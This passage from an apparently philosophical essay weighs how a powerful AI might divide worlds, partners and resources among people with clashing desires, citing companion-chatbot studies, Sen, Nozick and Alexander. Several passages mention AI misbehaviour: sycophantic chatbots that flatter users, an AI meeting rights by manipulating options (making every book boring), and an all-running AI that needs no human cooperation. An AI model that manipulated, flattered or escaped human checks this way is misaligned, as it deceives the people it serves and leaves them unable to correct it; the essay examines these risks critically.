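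People who give up human partners affect those who still want one. If the three men who want sex three times a week all move in with artificial partners, two men remain for five women, so three women who want a human partner won't have one. One commenter also feared that companies would shape people's tastes until they truly preferred artificial partners. An AI that then gave everyone what they wanted would be satisfying desires that the companies had created.

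### What AI companions do to people now

Today's AI companions are chatbots that play a friend or lover. They are much cruder than the partners in Yudkowsky's essay and probably feel nothing, but researchers can test whether they relieve loneliness and whether they draw people away from one another.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another new student, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?* reports that loneliness fell by 9 per cent among those who texted a person and by 2 per cent in each of the other groups. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and eased bad moods for a while, but students were more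 likely to show care in return when texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the chance to give something back may be what a chatbot lacks. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that lovers get caught up in each other's feelings.

New students are surrounded by potential friends, and Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have overtaken. A better companion might do more for someone who is housebound, but other trials have also found little benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion, or playing word games. The 155 who finished showed no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships.

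*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions still left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, but made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. Around 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

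That result is awkward for an AI that measures welfare by desires. It should give these people more of the companion if it goes by what they seek out, but not if it goes by what they enjoy or what improves their health.

The evidence that ordinary AI assistants reduce contact between people is stronger than one might expect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which also reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person meetings. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small, and mood and general well-being did not change significantly. About a quarter of the one-day group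 dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the fourteen-day group, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

About 84 per cent of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done rather than for company. Some who gave it up began asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. People often meet because they need something from each other, so an AI that met every practical need would remove many of their reasons to meet, even if nobody wanted an artificial friend.

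Long-term users of companions show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more involved with their companions had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person explained most of the link. But the users chose how much to use their companions, so people with few friends may have turned to them more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 participants. Those who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, but they also chose how long to talk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have found that companions reduce loneliness.

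AI may also change what people expect from one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. After three weeks with an AI that kept affirming their views, people were less satisfied with their real social interactions and nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. When people could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the flattering one because it made them feel most understood.

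*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to Yudkowsky's scenario. It is a diary and interview study of sixteen young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. They reported feeling better, learning social skills and gaining the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. They also said they had become less interested in romance with people, and that the relationship was like a drug they could not give up. Sixteen people are too few to show how common these experiences are, but their accounts suggest how someone could be better off with an artificial partner and still make human partners harder for other people to find.

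### Partners made to order

Conscious artificial partners would avoid the objection about sympathy, because they could love someone back. Yudkowsky leaves them out of his argument, noting only that they raise different objections. Several of his readers preferred them. One expected most people to want companions who are really conscious, and thought they would be enough like humans to have lives of their own and join the rest of society. Men and women would then have no reason to split into two species.

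The AI could also correct an imbalance by creating new people who would not belong to anyone. In the ten-person example, it could leave the three exact couples as they are and create two women who want sex three times a week and two men who want it once. All fourteen people could then have an exact match. The newcomers would not have to love anyone in particular and, like everybody else, could choose among the people who suited them.

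Making a woman who wants Stephen above everything else is harder to defend. A defender can say that she would not exist otherwise, so the AI has not made her worse off if her life is worth living. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining how an act can harm someone who would not exist without it the non-identity problem. A defender can also say that nobody chooses their first desires. Evolution gave most people the wish for a partner, and parents influence what their children come to love.

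But evolution does not design one person for another's benefit, and decent parents don't raise a daughter to want only what suits her brother. As with the willing servant in a private universe, one can reasonably think the AI wrongs a person it designs for someone else, even if she is happy and never complains. Someone who thinks only welfare matters will disagree, and pointing to her happiness will not settle the argument.

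Both sides should also accept that there is a practical problem. Her happiness depends on Stephen, who wants Helen. If he turns her down, the AI will have added a second disappointed person. It could reduce this risk by making her able to fall in love with someone else, but then she may leave Stephen even if he comes to love her. To guarantee that she will keep loving Stephen, the AI would have to limit what she can want.

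One reader imagined creating both partners at once, as in the Garden of Eden, so that each is made for the other. This is fairer because it is mutual, and the partners' desires fit from the start. But it doesn't help people who are already alive and looking for someone.

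## What happens when people care how others live?

Someone looking for love needs one other person to want them back, but some desires concern everybody, including people they will never meet. Suppose each of the hundred people at the lake now has their own lake. One woman thinks motorboats are cruel to fish and wants nobody to race them anywhere, while fifty of the others race every weekend on lakes she will never see. The AI can't give her what she wants without stopping them, however many lakes it digs.

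Philosophers call a desire about how other people live an external preference. People may want no one to blaspheme, no one to suffer in any world, a way of life to survive, or their own group to rank highest. A single blasphemer in any world would frustrate the first wish. Someone who wants a language to survive needs many other people, though not everyone, to keep speaking it. If two groups both want to rank highest, at least one will be disappointed.

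Keeping the worlds secret from each other would help her only if welfare consists of pleasure. If it consists of satisfied desires, the boats make her worse off even if she never hears about them.

Kosoy, who proposed private utopias, expects most people to care little about what happens far away. But weak desires add up when many people share them. Suppose blaspheming is worth 10 points to one man, and each believer loses a thousandth of a point when he does it. Once there are more than 10,000 believers, an AI that maximises everyone's total points will stop him, even if he is alone in his own universe.

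### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that when people have desires about how others live, protecting each person's private choices can block a change that everyone wants. In his example, two men might read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then widely thought obscene. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would like it even more if Prude had to read it.

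| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose we think that what a man reads is his own business. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather leave it unread than read it himself, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto condition "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome we choose, another ranks higher.

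The difficulty is general. Suppose Ann has the final say between outcomes *a* and *b*, and Bob has it between *c* and *d*. From best to worst, Ann ranks them *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and Bob ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Ann's choice puts *a* above *b*, and both prefer *b* to *c*. Bob's choice puts *c* above *d*, and both prefer *d* to *a*, so the overall ranking is circular. No procedure can therefore handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimous ones, give even two people a final say of this kind, and always avoid circular rankings.

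A value maximiser avoids cycles by ranking worlds by a number, but it gives up the private sphere to do so. If each man's best outcome is worth 10 to him, his middle one 6 and his worst 0, the total is 16 when Prude reads the book, 10 when nobody does and 6 when Lewd does. The minimum and the product are also highest when Prude reads it. Other numbers could make the total highest when nobody reads it, but not when Lewd does, because both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it.

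Yet if the AI gives each man a private world, a copy of the book and no further instructions, only Lewd will read it. Separate worlds fully protect each man's choice, but they lead to this outcome even though both men would prefer the same alternative.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argues that comparing how strongly people feel, which helps with Arrow's theorem, does not help here. Lewd has a claim to decide what he reads because it is his own life, and that claim would be just as good if Prude felt more strongly about the choice than he did.

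### What each way out gives up

Many of Sen's critics, including Nozick, say that he misdescribed rights. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, discuss an example in which two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. One wants their shirts to match and the other wants them to differ. Neither knows what the other wants, so each chooses the shirt whose worst possible outcome is less bad, and both end up in white. The one who wanted to differ would now prefer to be in blue. By Sen's definition, society has violated that person's right to choose a shirt, although nobody interfered with the choice.

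The critics therefore treat a right as control over one's own actions, which others have a duty not to interfere with, rather than a guarantee about outcomes. The economist James Buchanan, who criticised Sen's account in a 1975 talk mentioned in *Buchanan as Classical Liberal*, also understood rights this way. On this view, Lewd reads the book, Prude doesn't, and nobody has wronged either of them.

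That is a better description of most rights, but it leaves both men with a result they would gladly change. Sen replies that liberty includes being able to get what one would choose in private life, as well as controlling the choice. Pattanaik and Xu add that a list of permitted actions can miss what a right is for. For example, an employer may be free to dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion, so the list has to mention motives. This would be a serious gap in rules for a very capable AI, which could leave Lewd free to read whatever he likes while making sure every book within reach bores him.

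Sen also complains that this approach rules out weighing one violation of a right against another, even when a small violation would prevent many large ones. The economist Robert Sugden argues in *Rights* that ruling this out makes sense if rights matter because people would agree to them.

Another way out is a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Both men get something they prefer, but each gives up the control that the right was meant to protect. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed weakening rights so that people can bargain them away like this. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* also weakens rights, but differently. It concedes that its solutions have defects too, and that one has to judge which defects are the least damaging.

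The contract also needs someone to enforce it, because Lewd will be tempted to read the book anyway. In the blog post *Lewd and Prude*, Holbo (2009) sees nothing illiberal in two eccentrics making an odd bargain. One commenter objected that the state would have to punish Lewd if he picked up the book a week later, and that a liberal state shouldn't enforce some contracts, such as paying drug addicts to be sterilised. Holbo answered that the law can refuse the worst contracts without refusing all the foolish ones. But in a private universe the AI enforces the contract, and it would have to watch what Lewd reads for as long as the promise lasts.

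In an essay for Econlib, the economist Pedro Schwartz suggests using property instead. If Lewd owns the only copy of the book, he can sell it unread to Prude, who locks it away. That works if Lewd wants the money more than the book and nobody can print another copy. An AI could print one in a second, and Lewd could then ask to be paid again.

The remaining option is to ignore each man's wishes about the other's reading. This avoids the circle, because Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't. But the AI then disregards something both men agree on. Sen thought in 1970 that liberty might depend less on rules for collective choice than on people coming to respect one another's choices. He later proposed that liberty and unanimity should each sometimes give way to the other, depending partly on which compromises people endorse.

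Dennis Mueller argues in *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) that if the writers of a constitution choose the right actions to protect, such conflicts will be unlikely and will do little harm when they occur. This seems plausible for books and shirts, but less so for religion, where many people care intensely about what others do.

### Leaving some desires out of the count

Several philosophers and economists think that certain desires should not count at all. They disagree about which.

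Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up everyone's utility, still wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards a man gives us no reason to help him hurt somebody else. Harsanyi would ignore the man's hostile desires but still count him as a member of the moral community. This would exclude a desire for a neighbour to be miserable, but not the desires of Prude, who may sincerely believe that he is protecting Lewd.

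The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and objected to counting even kind external preferences. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If their wishes count, each swimmer's desire counts more than once. Similarly, if Ann has ten devoted relatives and Bob has none, an AI that counts what the relatives want for Ann will favour her over Bob because more people love her. Counting a racist majority's wish that others should get less is a worse case of the same mistake.

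Dworkin's rule would protect the blasphemer and both readers, but Dworkin recognised that it is hard to apply, because desires about one's own life are often mixed with desires about other people's. Stephen's desire to live with Helen, for example, is about both his life and hers. An AI that deleted every desire involving another person would delete most of what he cares about. It could keep his wish for her company and drop his wish that she refuse other men, but many husbands would say that these are a single desire.

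In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin compared filtering desires before adding them up with blocking bad results afterwards, which is how rights usually work. He defended the filter partly by arguing that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone ashamed of his envy, for example, may be glad if a planner ignores it. That argument covers only desires people disown, so it doesn't apply to Prude, who is proud of his.

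The order matters more for an AI than for a legislature. If an AI counts a billion believers' wish that nobody blaspheme, but a rule forbids it to silence anyone, it still has a large incentive to get the same result by some permitted means, as with the boring books. If the wish is never counted, the AI doesn't have that incentive.

In a harder case, a man uses his private universe to torture a simulated woman who can feel pain, and a stranger in another universe wants this to stop. The stranger's wish is an external preference, since it concerns how someone else lives. If the AI excludes that wish under Dworkin's rule and counts only the residents it built the universes for, it also leaves out the woman's pain, and nothing in its total counts against the torture.

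Torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and it would be just as wrong if no stranger minded. An AI could therefore protect her without giving any weight to the stranger's wish, by counting everyone who can suffer and excluding malice. Counting her is not always enough by itself. If she loses 100 points and 1,000 spectators each gain one, adding up the points still gives the torture a net gain of 900. Harsanyi's rule excludes the spectators' pleasure in her pain, which leaves only her loss of 100.

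This solution works less well when nobody can tell whether the woman feels anything. The number of upset strangers is poor evidence of whether she does. Their underlying desire is for the torture to stop if she feels it, so the AI should try to find out and be cautious in the meantime.

A believer can say something similar about blasphemy. She thinks blasphemy is wrong whether or not it upsets her, so an AI that treats her conviction as a preference has misunderstood it. She and the stranger are both making moral claims about someone else's private world. Most readers will accept the stranger's claim and reject hers, probably because the torture has a victim and the blasphemy, as far as they can see, does not. That is a moral judgment, and whoever designs the filter has to make it. An AI that refused to make it would have to enforce both demands or neither.

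### Not everyone can be first

Envy is on Harsanyi's list, but many people who wish nobody ill still want to do well compared with others. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term positional goods for things that growth cannot supply to everyone, such as leading jobs and secluded country houses. He compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. For an AI, the important case is a good whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others do.

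When 100 people are ranked from 1 to 100 without ties, their average rank is always 50.5. An AI can change who comes first and make everyone a thousand times richer, but it cannot improve the average rank. If all they wanted was a higher rank, no one could gain unless someone else lost.

One possible answer is to have many rankings. If 100 people are each best at a different pursuit, everyone can be first at something. This already happens to some extent, since a good gardener need not mind losing at chess. But dividing people into separate groups isn't enough. Ten groups of ten have ten winners instead of one, but the average person is still in the middle of a group, and if everyone is in a group of one, nobody has beaten anyone. Many rankings help only if people compete in several and care most about the ones they do well in, and if others respect those pursuits enough for success in them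 to matter.

An AI could also create the losers, as in Kosoy's own private utopia. To put each of eight billion people at the top of a group of ten, it would need to create 72 billion others. If these others are conscious and care about status, the AI would increase the number of disappointed people. If they are unconscious, each person would only outrank things that aren't competing. That may satisfy somebody who enjoys the feeling of winning, but it won't satisfy somebody who wants to be admired, or a nation that wants to be greater than its actual neighbours.

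How much people care about rank seems to depend on what they are comparing. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income and higher rank. Concern with rank was strongest for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and weakest for holidays. In a representative Swedish sample, Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues (2007) likewise found that people cared a good deal about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure or car safety compared.

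The answers are hypothetical, and although half of the respondents at one university school chose rank, that doesn't mean half of humanity would give up half its income for it. Still, an AI can give everybody more free time without making many people feel they have fallen behind, whereas people lose some of the benefit of extra income when everybody else gets it too.

These differences also make exchange possible. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that high-ranking people in a firm in effect pay for their rank by earning less than they contribute, while lower-ranking people earn more than they contribute in return for accepting a lower rank. If some people care about rank and others would rather have long holidays, an AI could let both get more of what they want. This would not work if everyone insisted on the top place.

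### Trading across moral differences

People can make similar exchanges when they disagree about right and wrong. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight poverty and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each thinks the trade has made the world better, though neither has persuaded the other.

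Opponents can trade too. In Ord's other main example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. The trade can make sense even if each believes that their own side uses money twice as well. Each would then see the two campaign gifts as equivalent to a single gift of $500 to their own side, while the trade gives Oxfam $2,000. Each therefore does better by trading if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

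A trade has to leave both parties better off than they would be without it, and sometimes no single option does. Suppose two people each get 5 points, by their own moral standards, from working on separate projects. Working together on one person's project gives that person 8 points and the other 4, so whichever project they choose, one of them will refuse. Ord points out that they can toss a coin for whose project to join, which gives each an expected 6 points, or one can compensate the other by moving some donations.

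This gives the AI a gentler way to treat the blasphemer. If a billion believers each lose a thousandth of a point, they lose a million points in total. They could persuade him to stop by offering him something worth 20 points, which would leave both him and them better off. Each believer would rather let the others contribute, but an AI could organise the contributions.

But other people may then take up blasphemy so that they can be paid to stop. Ord recognises this danger and gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this could make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did harm. That seems too optimistic, because one person may benefit from paying even when everyone who shares their view would be better off if nobody ever paid.

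People can also create this problem deliberately by making threats. A man who takes no pleasure in torture could announce that he will fill his universe with suffering unless others give him part of their computing power. Everyone is better off if they agree than if he carries out the threat, so the deal passes the test that both parties gain. The AI could refuse to recognise such deals by comparing them with what he would have done if bargaining were impossible. Ord calls the corresponding problem between ordinary people counterfactual trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and even Paul can't be sure. An AI that predicts people well might judge this better than they can, but people would also have a reason to become, in advance, the sort of person who would carry out the threat.

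Bargaining also preserves existing inequality. Someone who begins with almost nothing may accept terrible terms because the alternative is worse. Kaushik Basu remarks in *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) that much of economics relies on free contract, though economists seldom discuss what makes a choice voluntary. The simulated woman is in an even weaker position, since she has nothing to offer and may not be a party to any deal. Strangers who care about her can buy her safety, but she is safe only while they still care and can pay.

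Finally, some people will not trade. Many who accept absolute duties still can, because a duty never to lie oneself, for example, allows trades over many other things. Ord also suggests a currency that people could spend only on moral services, to spare them the discomfort of pricing something sacred in money. But a believer who thinks it wicked to tolerate blasphemy on any terms would refuse payment in either currency. If a blasphemer feels equally strongly about free speech, the AI has to decide between them.

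The wish for a way of life to survive falls somewhere in between. People who want a language to last could pay strangers to speak it at home, but the strangers may stop when the payments do. It would be safer to find people who want to speak it anyway and help them live near one another.

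## Could people sort themselves into communities, and how many would they need?

People could sort themselves into communities without waiting for an AI to do it. Welsh speakers who want Welsh-speaking neighbours, for example, could found a town, invite anyone who wants to live that way, and let people leave if they change their minds. If people did this for every way of life, nobody would have to decide which life is best or whose desires count for more. The AI would only have to provide the land and keep the peace.

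### Nozick's framework

Robert Nozick worked out this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that also contains the experience machine. To show how much people differ, he lists about three dozen, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Frank Sinatra, adds the reader and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for them all. He also asks whether their society would have cities, marriage, religion and private property, and finds it incredible that these questions have a single best set of answers.

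Nozick then supposes that you can create a world, with other people in it, by imagining it. Everyone in it has the same power, so anyone who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and leave. If that leaves your world short of people, you may give it up and imagine a better one. If the process ever ends, it ends in stable worlds, whose inhabitants cannot imagine any other lasting world they would rather live in. He calls a world that some people may not leave an "east-berlin". Yudkowsky's Mars is one, because the AI has put Helen out of Stephen's reach.

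The freedom to leave limits what people can take from one another. Nobody can be the absolute ruler of a stable world, since the subjects would do better in the same world without the ruler. Worlds also compete for members, so Nozick expects each person to receive about as much as their presence is worth to the others. To stop people from getting around these limits, Nozick forbids imagining people in a way that you know will make them want to stay. This rules out slaves who want nothing except to be slaves in that very world, as well as the willing servants and made-to-order partners of earlier sections.

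He also doesn't allow the imagined people to have wants directed at a particular person, such as Stephen's wish for Helen, because these would block his argument about what each person receives. So the model works best for desires that many different people could satisfy, such as a wish for lively neighbours, and least well for people in love.

Real communities fall further short of the ideal because people can't create the members they lack, communities interfere with each other, moving is expensive, and some communities keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick still thinks that a wide range of communities would bring more people close to the life they want than any single one could. In his words, "Utopia is a framework for utopias." Communities can be as strict as they like. A kibbutz, for example, may require members to share equally or leave. The framework's only jobs are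 to stop communities from attacking each other, settle their disputes and protect the right to leave.

Nozick has a second argument, for people who believe that one society is best for everyone. He argues that nobody is clever enough to design that society in advance, so it is better to let people try many communities, abandon the bad ones, and copy and improve the rest. An AI that can predict every argument Stephen will offer might also predict how a community would turn out, which would weaken this argument considerably. The first argument would be unaffected, because people would still differ however well the AI understood them.

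Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains that the framework can in principle satisfy everybody's desires about their own community at the same time, but not their external preferences. A missionary who wants the whole world to convert, for example, will be disappointed as long as one person holds out.

Bader also points out that a community nobody leaves may not be a good one. People may stay because moving costs too much, because they wrongly think a better community would collapse, or because they lack the will to go. Killing or brainwashing every dissatisfied member would also make a community stable. An AI should therefore not measure its success by how many people stay.

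### Three people who cannot settle

A blocking group is a set of people who would all do better by leaving the present arrangement together. An arrangement is stable if it has no blocking group, but sometimes no stable arrangement exists.

Suppose Eve, Fay and Gwen, three of the four friends who could not divide two rooms between them, now have as many worlds as they like and need not live with Hana. Eve still prefers to live with Fay, Fay with Gwen, and Gwen with Eve, but each would rather live with either one of the others than with both or alone.

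| Arrangement | Who would leave together |
|---|---|
| All three alone | Any two |
| All three together | Any two |
| Eve with Fay, Gwen alone | Fay and Gwen |
| Fay with Gwen, Eve alone | Gwen and Eve |
| Gwen with Eve, Fay alone | Eve and Fay |

When Eve lives with Fay, for instance, Fay would rather be with Gwen, and Gwen would rather be with Fay than alone. Adding more worlds doesn't help, because the friends already had enough.

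Suppose each woman values living with her favourite companion at 3, with the other one at 2, as a trio at 1 and alone at 0. The AI could rotate the three pairs, so that each woman spends a third of her time with each friend and a third alone. That gives everyone an average of about 1.7, compared with 1 for the trio. But Eve and Fay could get 3 and 2 by staying together for good, and the same goes for the other two pairs. The rotation lasts only if all three bind themselves to it. Nozick would let them sign a contract to rotate and let someone enforce it. Bader observes that such contracts fit badly with the framework, because a woman who changes her mind after signing is stuck in a world she no longer wants to live in.

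Nozick knew he had not proved that stable worlds exist. For example, if a community of n people produces n² units of welfare and shares them equally, each member gets n, so everybody keeps leaving for a larger community. He was still fairly hopeful, because people gain a great deal from the company of others with varied talents, and those others give up little by providing it. He thought nobody would choose to be the only brilliant person in a mediocre world, though Kosoy's plans for a private utopia suggest that some people might.

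### The archipelago

Scott Alexander, who later reviewed *Deep Utopia*, proposed something similar in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He wants communities because other people's behaviour affects us even when they leave us free to choose. When he was on a diet, colleagues kept putting open boxes of free doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he kept eating them. He would have been better off in a workplace without doughnuts. But if a government may ban whatever causes this kind of indirect harm, every faction will try to use that power against the others.

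Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives, social-justice activists, believers in free markets and people who want to lose weight each set up an island with its own charter. A central government, UniGov, forbids war, stops one island's pollution from harming another, and keeps out any broadcasts an island does not want. It also gives a free ticket to anyone who asks to leave, and destroys any city that tries to keep them from leaving.

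Children are the hardest problem, because they have not chosen their island. Alexander's example is a conservative Christian couple whose daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to the nearest UniGov embassy and fly out the next day, but only if she knows she can. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child has to take a class about the other islands and how to reach them. Some parents will have moved to their island to keep their children from hearing about such places. Nozick raises the same problem but does not solve it.

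A rough calculation suggests that many children would want to leave. Suppose a community fits its founders exactly, and measure loss by squared distance as before. If r is the correlation between the founders' desires and their children's, a child's average loss is 2(1 − r) times what it would be in a single world built around everybody's average desires. When r is 0.5, children are on average no better off than in that single world, and when r is lower, they are worse off. Alexander's capital, a neutral city that admits anyone, might suit many of them better than another island built around strong views.

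Adults may not leave either. Alexander concedes that few Americans move for political reasons, though they can already go to Canada or to any of fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws. They have houses, jobs, friends and families where they are. Nozick makes a similar point about communities that change after people have settled in them, and suggests that members could agree in advance on compensation. An AI could supply a new house, a job and language lessons, but it could not bring friends and relatives unless they wanted to move too.

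UniGov also grows as Alexander answers objections. It starts with an army, then takes on children's classes, child protection and higher taxes for people who leave an island after benefiting from its expensive schools. Because communities might segregate by race, he adds redistribution from rich communities to poor ones. Each addition addresses a real problem but gives UniGov another power it could abuse. Nozick wanted a much smaller central authority, and he still thought that how to control it was a difficult problem on which he had nothing new to offer.

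The problem is worse if the central authority is a very capable AI. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey, while such an AI might not need anyone's help. People could leave any island they disliked, but they would still live under the AI if it ran everything. Bader notes that any framework is imposed on people who would have preferred a different one.

### Dividing the cosmos by values

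*Stratified Utopia* (2025), a LessWrong essay, divides the universe among values instead of among people. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children or going to parties, from exotic ones, such as maximizing total wellbeing. A few planets could satisfy the mundane values almost completely, and another billion galaxies would add nothing. Every galaxy matters for the exotic values, but leaving out Earth would hardly affect them. The essay therefore proposes giving Earth and its surroundings to the mundane values and nearly everything else to the exotic ones.

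The universe would then consist of shells. The innermost would resemble the present world, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. People in shells further out would live for centuries, those beyond them would have mechanical bodies, and those further still would live in simulations. The outermost shell may contain no people, only matter arranged however people's exotic values would favour after long reflection.

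In the author's example, the mundane side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, while the exotic side values them the other way round. Dividing everything equally gives each side 50.5, but if each side takes the resources it values more, both get 100 out of a possible 101. Such a division would largely meet Wei Dai's complaint that a future of private utopias would be almost as disappointing to a utilitarian as extinction, because the utilitarian would get nearly all the galaxies and most other people would hardly miss them.

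This works only if the two sides want different things. A utilitarian and someone who wants to fill the universe with beautiful objects would both want every distant galaxy, and neither would be close to satisfied with half. People with unusual tastes also don't always want to live far away. Someone may want both a mechanical body and a home within walking distance of the real Jerusalem.

One reader objected that some people's utopias are unbearable to others. If one person thinks wild nature is full of terrible suffering and another thinks a world managed by AI is torture for everyone in it, no boundary between them will satisfy both. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about suffering everywhere, and so would care far more about the distant galaxies than about Earth. But the author had no good answer for someone who cares only about suffering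 on Earth, and raised a harder case. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were removed to make room for it. A copy of the Temple Mount in another galaxy would satisfy neither side.

The same reader thought a war over the cosmos would end with one side taking everything. The author does not think the scheme is very likely either. It needs four things to go right, and the author puts their probabilities at 75, 50, 45 and 30 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent.

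A more troubling feature is the "firewalls" that would keep people in the inner shells from learning about the outer ones. The author proposes them because ordinary life might seem trivial beside what was happening elsewhere. But the people inside would have shorter and probably worse lives than people further out, without knowing that they had an alternative. The author admits that this seems unjust and suggests moving them outwards when they die, if they would agree on reflection. Under Alexander's proposal, they would learn about the other shells at school. This seems better, because people can't choose a shorter life over a longer one if they don't know the longer one is possible. To keep ordinary life from seeming trivial, it would be enough to let people ask not to be reminded of the other shells.

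### What another world costs

If creating worlds took no resources and people wanted no company, the best number would be one per person. Otherwise, an extra world is worth creating only if it improves people's lives enough to outweigh the resources it uses and the company they lose. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) studies this trade-off for countries. A large country spreads the cost of things like defence over many taxpayers, but its people disagree more about what the government should do. The Independent Institute's review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book, *The Size of Nations*, calls this disagreement the "one size fits all" problem. *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2022) reviews later theories, which focus on the same trade-off.

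None of this work concerns worlds that an AI might build, but a simplified version of the trade-off carries over easily. Suppose people differ in one desire, such as how much noise they like, and their ideals are spread evenly along a line of length 1. Each person loses one unit of welfare for each unit of distance between their ideal and their world. If the AI builds N evenly spaced worlds, each serves a stretch of length 1/N. People in the middle of a stretch lose nothing and people at its ends lose 1/(2N), so the average loss is 1/(4N). Let k be what one world costs per head when the whole population shares the bill. Then

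cost per head = 1/(4N) + kN,

which is lowest when N = 1/(2√k).

| Number of worlds | Average distance | Cost per head if k = 0.01 | Cost per head if k = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.2501 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.1252 |
| 5 | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.0505 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.505 | **0.01** |

The best number of worlds is 5 when k is 0.01 and 50 when k is 0.0001, so k has to fall a hundredfold for the best number to rise tenfold. To justify a separate world for each of eight billion people, k would have to fall to about 4 × 10⁻²¹. It would have to be this small because, when preferences lie on a single line, everyone has many others with almost the same preferences and gives up very little by sharing a world with them.

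People who can leave freely may build more worlds than this. Alesina and Spolaore's model implies that there will generally be more countries than is efficient, and that democratisation leads to secessions. This can happen when people who leave do not count the loss to those who stay. Suppose running a world takes 100 points a year, and 100 people contribute 1 point each. Forty of them could start their own world, which would also take 100 points, or 2.5 each. If it suited them better by 2 points each, they would each gain half a point by leaving. But the sixty who remained would now contribute 1.67 each, and the whole population would be 20 points worse off.

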